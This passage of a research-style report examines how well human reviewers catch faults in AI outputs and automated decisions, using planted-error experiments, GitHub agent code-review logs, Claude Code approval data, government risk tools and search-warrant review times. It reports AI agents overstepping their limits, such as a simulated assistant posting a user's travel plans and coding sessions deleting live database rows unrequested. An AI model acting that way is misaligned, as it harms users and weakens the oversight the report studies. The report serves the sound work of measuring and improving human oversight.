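The 80% catch rate in that table is an assumption, and it is far too high for many kinds of review. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors, and the reviewers have done poorly.

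Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of how peer review has developed, none spotted more than five. Godlee and colleagues also varied whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether reviewers had to sign their reports. Neither affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

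Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. All the reviewers were sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. They found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. The training had little effect. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

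These reviewers wrote reports on the papers, so most had presumably read them. The five-error rule flags a reviewer 56% of the time if they catch 29% of errors, as the *BMJ* reviewers did on the first paper. An organisation that sets its threshold by guessing what a careful reviewer should catch could end up accusing most of its staff. It would do better to give the planted errors to some reviewers it has watched working carefully and set the threshold from their results.

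The *BMJ* data also suggest that planted errors can detect real differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors caught. If every reviewer had a 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4. The extra spread implies that individual catch rates have a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points. Some of that may come from changes in the same person's effort from day to day.

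These numbers carry over only partly to approval queues, because a reviewer who finds any one of a paper's nine serious errors has a reason to reject the whole paper. At a 29% catch rate per error, the chance of finding at least one of the nine would be 95% if the catches were independent. An AI-written refund or patient message may contain a single fault, and a reviewer who misses it has no other error to catch.

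More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often, compared with under 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. The decisions therefore carried some information about what the reviewers had noticed, even though the reviewers missed most of the errors.

### Doctors checking AI drafts and AI diagnoses

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on a task much closer to an approval queue. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelt a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication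 of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty message and still left the error in. An edit in the decision record is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the rest of the draft. After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

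The individual percentages are rough because there were only 20 doctors and four errors. The pattern is still informative, because the doctors were qualified to review these messages, they handle similar ones at work, and more than one draft in five contained a serious error.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made an AI's recommendations worsen during a trial, which they reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first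 block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their catch rate. That is only 8 points above the 50% that a participant would have caught on average by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin, though it is far above the testers' 13.6%. Because the last block contained no correct AI answers, it also can't show whether participants could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

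Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification. This was supposed to help them resist a faulty AI, but in the last block they caught only 52% of the errors, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial classifications did not get less accurate over the four blocks, but their confidence in them fell. Many apparently responded to disagreement with the AI by doubting themselves instead of the AI. Across both groups, only six people reported noticing the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

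The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. It is therefore unclear how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures. Still, the result suggests that requiring reviewers to record an independent judgement may do little to prevent deference, even though it makes deference visible in the log.

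### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the heart-sound trial, half of the AI's answers were wrong. An approval queue usually contains far fewer errors, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

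Later studies also found the effect in mammograms and baggage scans, including among professionals. The effect matters in these searches because the targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America. Reading an AI's contract summary is a different task from searching an image, so the exact figures won't carry over, but the direction of the effect probably will. If so, reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the AI improves, even apart from any rational decision to check less.

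A majority vote may not help reviewers catch rare faults. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 10% of images contained a target, and individual labellers missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote magnifies whichever answer most people give. For rare faults, it makes more sense to let any single reviewer stop an output, though this produces more false alarms.

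Airport security uses a version of the planted error called threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who spots the fake threat learns at once that it was fake. A screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training. Many countries require the system, mainly for training and monitoring, but it also makes threats appear more often. Detection rates rose at airports that adopted it compared with airports that did not. The detailed performance data are secret, so it is hard to know how large the benefit is or which settings produce it.

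Becker and colleagues tested the effect of planting targets on students looking for a letter T among Ls. Real targets appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, each with a target that feedback then pointed out. This raised the share of real targets that the students found. A later experiment, with two kinds of target, showed that the benefit did not depend on the feedback. Planting made the students expect more targets, and they found 78.9% of the kind planted most often, up from 70.5%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

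Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Becker's experiments also planted targets at a very high rate, in one display in six, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Few organisations would let fakes make up a sixth of their reviewers' work, and a rate of 1% may do little to improve vigilance.

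### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A catch rate on planted errors is useful only if it helps predict how well reviewers catch the AI's own errors. Becker and colleagues told students to look for either a T or an O but planted only one of them, and the students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. If an organisation plants wrong amounts in refunds, its reviewers may likewise get better at checking amounts but no better at noticing that a refund is going to the wrong person.

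The choice of planted error can also greatly change the measured catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and 5.9% of the actions that the task required, a difference of about 54 percentage points. But 88% of them allowed one of the overreaching actions, phoning the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed another, posting publicly that the user was travelling. The same group would have looked like rubber-stampers if the test had planted only the phone call, and careful if it had planted only the public post.

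The phone call is also a problem because some participants probably thought it was a good idea. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. A participant may therefore make a sensible decision to approve an action and still be counted as missing an error. Errors planted to monitor individual reviewers should be ones that competent people agree are wrong once they see them.

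Yan also had another group first set their own rules for each type of action, and most chose to have the assistant ask every time. When it asked about the seven overreaching actions, this group approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because recruitment was partly non-random and people with stricter rules never saw some of the actions. Still, a catch rate measured under one approval procedure may not hold under another.

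AI reviewers have their own blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. A test that plants only wrong statements would therefore make AI reviewers in particular look better than they are. Litvak did not measure false alarms and says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

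Planted errors may also stand out. In the experiment with financial briefs, Lijo found that when the AI reviewer could look up only one line, it picked the altered figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice, so something about the altered figures must have looked suspicious. Real mistakes by a capable AI may be more plausible, since the AI had no reason to reject them when it wrote the draft.

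The best source of planted errors is therefore the AI's own past mistakes. An organisation can collect faults that back-checks or complaints have uncovered, remove details that would reveal they were planted, and put them back in the queue for reviewers who haven't seen them. This collection is biased too, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Ghanem's ratio of miss rates would show how well the planted errors represent real ones, if back-checks find enough real faults to estimate it.

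### Measuring without disturbing the queue

If planted errors make reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate will be higher than usual. Reviewers who know about the programme may try harder, and some will learn to recognise the fakes. But knowing about a study doesn't always make a difference. In Godlee's trial, one group received the paper as an ordinary request for review and did not know they were in a study, yet the trial found no significant differences in performance between its groups. The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew that someone was evaluating them, and 86% still approved the dangerous command.

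The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to plant errors rarely, at a steady rate and at random times, and to continue indefinitely. The catch rate then describes the queue as it normally runs, including any extra alertness the planting causes. If an organisation tests its reviewers intensively for one month and then stops, the catch rate describes only that month.

Planted errors must also never take effect, since some reviewers will approve them. Anthropic changed only the text that the tester saw, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. At airports, the fake gun exists only in the image. In a queue for refunds or patient messages, a separate system should hold the list of planted items and block each one after the approval step. If that system fails, all approved items should wait until it is working again.

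If a planted item is an altered copy of a real output, the correct version still needs a review, or a real customer will be left waiting. A reviewer who spots a dangerous error may also act outside the queue, for instance by phoning the patient, so as soon as they have made their decision, they should learn that the item was planted. The permanent log has to label planted items, because otherwise they will inflate the AI's apparent error rate and could end up in its training data.

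### Telling inattention from inability

A low catch rate may reflect inattention or inability, and laboratory studies show that both happen. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students missed 32% of targets when no extra ones were planted. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that had one, and in about 14% they looked straight at it but still answered that it wasn't there.

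Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the low-prevalence effect in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. Participants whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This points to inattention as the cause, at least in a task as simple as finding a letter, where everyone knows how to recognise the target. A reviewer checking legal or medical text could much more easily miss an error through lack of knowledge.

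A matched test can separate the two explanations for an individual reviewer. The organisation takes a pool of errors of similar difficulty and plants a random half in the reviewer's normal queue. It presents the other half in a separate session, mixed with sound items, and warns the reviewer that some items are faulty. The evidence and screen are the same as usual, but there is no quota or time limit. The score in that session shows roughly what the reviewer can do when trying.

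Suppose a reviewer catches one of ten planted errors in the queue and eight of ten in the session. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the reviewer can recognise these errors and something about normal work is stopping them. If they catch one in the queue and two in the session, they need training or different work, and a warning to pay more attention wouldn't help. With so few items, a smaller gap, such as three against six, could easily be luck.

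A large gap doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless, because the session removes both time pressure and distractions. To tell which matters, the organisation can repeat the session at the pace of the normal queue. If the score falls sharply, the workload is the cause. The organisation should also ask reviewers to mark anything they doubt, even if they approve it, to identify those who notice the error but feel unable to reject the output.

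The heart-sound trial included a version of this test. The participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer showed how well they could do unaided on the same recordings. From the second block onwards they did better alone than with the AI, so their misses came partly from deferring to it. Anthropic's experiment had no such comparison. Some testers may not have understood what the dangerous command would do, so an unknown number of the 86% who approved it may have read the prompt and seen nothing wrong.

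## Approval patterns in the logs of deployed AI systems

Logs of deployed systems cover months of real decisions by many reviewers, a larger record than experiments with planted errors can provide. But the logs rarely record which outputs were faulty, so researchers have to rely on comparisons, such as between the same reviewers' earlier and later decisions, or between decisions and their outcomes.

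### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, coding agents such as Copilot and Devin submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who review many agent-written pull requests become less careful. Their sample was 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests during about seven months of 2025, and who had submitted 11,429 reviews in total.

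Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by each person's experience and divided them into tenths. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comparing the first half of each reviewer's reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rates look low because most reviews (61% in the first tenth and 52% in the last) were only comments. They are also shares of reviews, whereas an approval rate is normally a share of items. On GitHub, one person can review the same pull request several times. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has approved in one of three reviews. If the agent gets the code right after one comment, the reviewer has approved in one of two. The rate therefore rises when an agent needs fewer rounds of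 correction, even if the reviewer's standards stay the same.

The log provides much weaker evidence about individual reviewers than about the group. Between the first and second halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. But the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, or about eight in each half. With so few, chance alone would give the difference between halves a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, close to the observed 25. A manager who flagged the reviewers with the biggest increases would therefore mostly be flagging chance variation. Outright rubber-stamping appeared rare in the records, with only five of the 400 reviewers approving in every review and 52 never approving.

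### Better code could explain the same pattern

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents may have improved.

Their main evidence is that reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments, which attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most tended to cut their comments the most (correlation −0.56). But approvals naturally have fewer comments, since a satisfied reviewer has less to point out.

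If approvals had no inline comments, the other 72.1% of early reviews must have averaged 1.40 comments each. If later non-approvals also averaged 1.40, the rise in approvals alone would bring the overall average down to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Some approvals do have comments, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it would still contribute to the correlation. Tracking comments per approval and per non-approval separately over time would show whether reviewers really put in less effort, but the paper reports neither figure.

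The timing data are also inconclusive. The median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues interpret as more time in the queue and less time inspecting. They measure from when the agent opens the pull request, so the figure includes any night or weekend before someone looked at it and, for a second or third review, the earlier rounds. The data don't measure inspection time, which could have risen or fallen.

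For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. This is good evidence against a general decline in reviewers' standards, but not against an improvement in agents, which would raise approvals of their code without affecting approvals of human code. Neither explanation accounts for the drop in approvals of human code. Teams may have started giving routine changes to agents and harder ones to people, which would push the two rates apart even if reviewers judged code as before.

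Yu and colleagues also found that approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date. Both increase together within one person's log, so 17 reviews provide only weak evidence for separating them. Experience can also raise approval rates for a good reason, because people who assign tasks to an agent learn which ones it does well.

Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by about 9 to 10 points each. The similarity suggests that the reviewers changed, but all three agents also received updates during the year, which could also explain the rises. Among the full group of repeat reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly distinguishable from zero.

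Even if reviewers did inspect less, that would not be enough to show habituation. Yu and colleagues reason that someone with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. But in Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer also checks less as the AI improves.

### What data would separate habituation from justified trust

The two explanations differ in how many faults get through. Take a reviewer whose approval rate rises from 90.2% to 94.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 2% throughout:

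| | AI error rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Faults in 200 approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 90.2% | 4 |
| Later, if the AI improved | 4% | 80% | 94.9% | 2 |
| Later, if the reviewer became careless | 10% | 33% | 94.9% | 14 |

The approval rate can't distinguish the last two rows, but having a second reviewer recheck 200 randomly chosen approvals probably could. The second reviewer should not know who approved each item or when. Bug reports and reversed changes take less work to collect, but they take time to arrive and miss faults that nobody notices.

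The AI may improve while the reviewer becomes less careful. To separate the two effects, the organisation also needs to re-check a random sample of everything the AI submitted, including rejected work, to measure the AI's error rate. Planting errors of constant difficulty would show whether the reviewer is catching a smaller share of them. If so, the organisation still has to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra errors that get through.

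Randomly assigning each week's pull requests to newcomers and veterans would isolate the effect of experience, because both groups would review work of similar quality. If veterans approve more, checking their extra approvals for faults would show whether experience has taught them something useful or made them careless. A rougher test is to compare changes in approval rates with the release dates of new agent versions. Justified trust should rise mainly after real improvements, while habituation should also build up between releases.

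### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively.

The contrast between plans and commands makes it less likely that users never read what they approve, because they would then approve both equally readily. Comparing how the same users treat different kinds of item also controls for much of what makes reviewers hard to compare, such as skill, strictness and how busy they are. Anthropic's published percentages don't quite do this because they are overall rates, and the people who answer the most prompts may not be the people who see the most plans. A better comparison would calculate both rates for each user.

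A lower rejection rate for commands than for plans would not prove that users are inattentive, because users have different reasons to reject each. They may reject a workable plan because it isn't what they want, while a command may only run a test or list files, which leaves little to object to. A 3% rejection rate would prove that users miss more than half of bad commands only if over 6% of commands were bad. If one in a thousand were bad, users who reject 3% would be stricter than necessary. The evidence that users miss dangerous commands comes from Anthropic's planted-command experiment, where the catch rate was 13.6%, and the production figures add little to it.

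Users also influence which prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. People presumably exempt commands they would approve anyway, so each new rule removes likely approvals from the log. The recorded approval rate can therefore fall even when users are checking less.

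A more informative comparison would group commands by how much damage they could do and use each user's handling of harmless commands as the baseline. A user who approves 99% of requests to read a file but 80% of requests to delete one is probably paying some attention, while a user who approves 97% of both, in about the same time, probably isn't.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those where the company's automatic classifier decided. The difference fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and Anthropic compared only flagged sessions. If the flagging worked differently in the two modes, the difference could be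 misleading.

### Overrides in public offices

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a limit that even a token reviewer can satisfy. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without giving a standard for it. The paper draws on policies and earlier research, not decision logs, and concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies assume. In one of its examples, London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

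One of the lowest recorded override rates comes from Poland, where job centres had to use a computerised profiling tool between 2014 and 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The tool scored answers to 24 questions and sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. It put about a third of them in the third profile, which in practice offered most people no help.

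Counsellors could change the profile the tool assigned, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry document cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The same document reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures can be true because, at a rate of 0.58%, a counsellor with 234 clients, the national average in 2014, would make only one or two changes. A rule that flagged everyone who had never overridden the tool would have flagged about half of the country's counsellors.

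The rate is low partly because the system discouraged disagreement. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. An organisation that asks for written reasons only when reviewers disagree will get fewer disagreements, whether or not its reviewers are paying attention.

The Polish log also leaves out many of the counsellors' decisions, such as how they asked the questions and which of the fixed answers they ticked. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Officials can shape the answers that go into a score and then accept the result, which leaves a record of perfect agreement. If the tool put 5% of people in the wrong profile, the recorded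 changes could have corrected at most about 12% of those mistakes, but nobody knows how many more the counsellors prevented or caused through the answers they entered.

Evidence about prison staff in Catalonia is less precise. Since 2009 they have used RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high to inform decisions such as parole. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi* reports that staff seem to accept the rating by default in most cases. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied laws, technical evaluations and official documents, argues that automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious lead professionals to set aside their own judgement. These claims describe a tendency and can't substitute for a count of overrides.

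If staff do accept the ratings by default, many of the ratings they accept turn out to be wrong. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm without the staff's contribution, found that the full version gave a high-risk rating to only 19% of people who went on to reoffend, and to 6% of those who did not.

A wrong forecast is harder to catch than a faulty contract or a dangerous command, because no one can tell from a file what a prisoner will do over the next five years. Dividing the override rate by the tool's error rate would therefore make even excellent staff look careless. It would be fairer to ask whether the ratings that staff changed became more accurate. That requires outcomes, which are hard to establish because a former prisoner may return to jail for a crime committed before the first sentence. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness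 in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) worked with sentencing specialists to determine outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Matching those outcomes with a log of changed ratings would show whether the changes made them more accurate.

### A software fault that tested child-welfare staff

A software fault in Allegheny County, in the US, provided a rare test of whether officials follow a risk score when it is wrong. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

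The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct scores, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. The fault amounted to an unplanned test, because it put errors into real cases when workers were not watching for them.

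The workers used their own judgment alongside the scores. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Later outcomes suggest they were right to do so. Of the investigated cases whose score should have been higher, the social workers who visited the families accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that score range.

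Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They turned down 34% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. If a mistaken label counts as a faulty output, their catch rate was 43% and their false-alarm rate was somewhat below 34%, so their discrimination was a little over 9 percentage points. The "false alarms" may also have been sensible, because the score was only one of the things workers were supposed to consider. Their decisions showed no clear adjustment for overestimated scores below the highest range.

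The workers probably did not recognise the fault. But they had the call and the county's full records, so they could see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that both conditions mattered, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The fault also mostly erased information that was plainly visible elsewhere, which is easier to make up for than an error that also appears in the source records.

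Other organisations could run the same analysis with little effort. When they discover that an AI system produced wrong outputs for a known period, they can use the log to compare how reviewers treated affected and unaffected items. Reviewers can't prepare for this test, and it uses real errors.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

Override rates alone could not have distinguished the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study from the child-welfare staff in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study. The judges disagreed with their algorithm at least as readily as the staff did. They overrode 18% of its recommendations overall: 54% of those to detain a defendant and 12% of those to release one. Yet about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while most of the staff's overrides that could be checked against outcomes look like good ones.

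Override rates did not separate the good judges from the bad ones either. The less skilled judges differed in giving too much weight to weak signals, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Each of those detentions would appear in a log as independent judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result in hiring from a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires.

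Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to care, such as public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so agreeing with the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

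In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. A reviewer who expects the same may read every file closely and still agree with the algorithm more often.

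Outcomes are much better evidence than override rates, but judging an individual by them takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and most of their estimates were still too imprecise to assess an individual judge reliably. But they did find real differences between judges. When they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. An organisation with similar data could learn that its reviewers differ widely in skill, and how many of them make the AI's decisions worse, well before it could fairly identify which ones.

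## Review time compared with the length of what was reviewed

Review time is more useful when compared with the length of the item, provided the log shows when the reviewer opened it. The GitHub data on AI-written code lacked that timestamp. Utah's courts have it for search warrants, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used it to measure how long judges spend on each warrant.

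### Three minutes per warrant

Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. In Utah, an officer submits an electronic application with an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search. The judge on call opens the application and approves or denies it. The judge's task resembles reviewing AI outputs because the texts are formulaic, most are probably sound, and approving one takes a few clicks.

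The data cover 33,465 applications to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Review time runs from when the judge opens the application to when the judge decides, and the system records both to the second. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds. The median was 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for denials, and a tenth of approvals took less than 57 seconds. Judges approved 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% eventually.

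The gap in review time between approvals and denials suggests that judges expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. Denials may also take longer partly because the judge has to give a reason. The researchers could not get the text of denied applications, so they could not tell whether those were also longer.

De Figueiredo and colleagues had the text of the approved warrants, so they compared each review time with the time needed to read that text at 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. Adults typically read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Judges probably read legal text faster, but 600 words a minute is roughly the speed of someone scanning a page for particular words. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

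That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. The median affidavit has 979 words. Reading it takes 4 minutes 7 seconds at 238 words a minute. At 350 words a minute it takes 2 minutes 48 seconds, which is almost exactly the median approval time. At 650 words a minute it takes 1 minute 30 seconds, and fewer than a quarter of approvals were that quick.

### Removing the easy warrants

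Judges who saw early results objected that many warrants need little reading. Drink-driving warrants, for example, mostly ask for a blood sample and differ in little more than the names, place and date. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without various kinds of easy warrant:

| Approvals included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
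| Without near-duplicates of other affidavits | 2:38 |
| Without resubmitted applications | 2:53 |

None of these exclusions changes the median much. The test for near-duplicates is weaker than it looks, because it removed every affidavit that closely matched another, including the first copy a judge saw. If judges read the first copy carefully and skimmed the rest, the test removed both the slow and the fast reviews. Comparing review times for first and later copies would have been more informative.

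The researchers also reduced the word counts, first by subtracting 188 words of standard text from each affidavit, then by using a language model to pick out only the facts of the case. Many approvals were still too quick for the judge to have read even those facts. But their median length is 465 words, which takes just under two minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 238 words a minute. A judge who went straight to the facts of a typical affidavit could have read them within the median approval time, so the study is much stronger evidence about the fastest approvals than about typical ones.

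### Warrants approved within a minute

After excluding drink-driving warrants and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 warrants that judges had approved in 60 seconds or less. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. The median review took 43 seconds. Reading 1,008 words in that time would require a speed of about 1,400 words a minute. Reading only the facts, which had a median length of 438 words, would require about 610 words a minute.

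de Figueiredo and colleagues read 40 of these warrants, chosen at random. Some were short or consisted mostly of the officer's credentials, which could justify a quick approval. Others were long and detailed. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, for which the officer had written nearly 2,700 words of justification. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize a "rose gold iPhone" that named neither an owner nor a place. The mistake was probably harmless in practice, but on its face the warrant could have applied to anyone's rose gold iPhone.

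The researchers also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random from the whole collection. They expected most to be justified and a few to be faulty, and they found several with very weak grounds. They give no overall fault rate for either sample, and they knew which warrants had been approved in under a minute. Their reading therefore shows what a hurried review can miss, but not whether quick approvals contain more faults than slow ones.

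### The study's limits and the judiciary's objections

De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no standard for how long a proper review should take. They also note that their times are upper limits, so the true reading times may be shorter.

A possible software fault would have the opposite effect. Some judges reported that the system had logged them out mid-review. If logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it. Earlier research makes it less likely that such a fault explains the whole result. In a 1985 study by Van Duizend and others, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

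The Utah judiciary rejects the study's conclusions. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had not made the suggested corrections. It did not specify the inaccuracies in the quoted statement. It also said that, according to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

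A 12-minute average does not contradict a three-minute median, because a few very long times can raise an average a lot. In the study's data, the average was 22:45, or 9:03 after the researchers removed 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* shows the same pattern in a single year of data. The average was about eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three minutes. If the judiciary published its own median, it would be easier to see whether the two sides really disagree.

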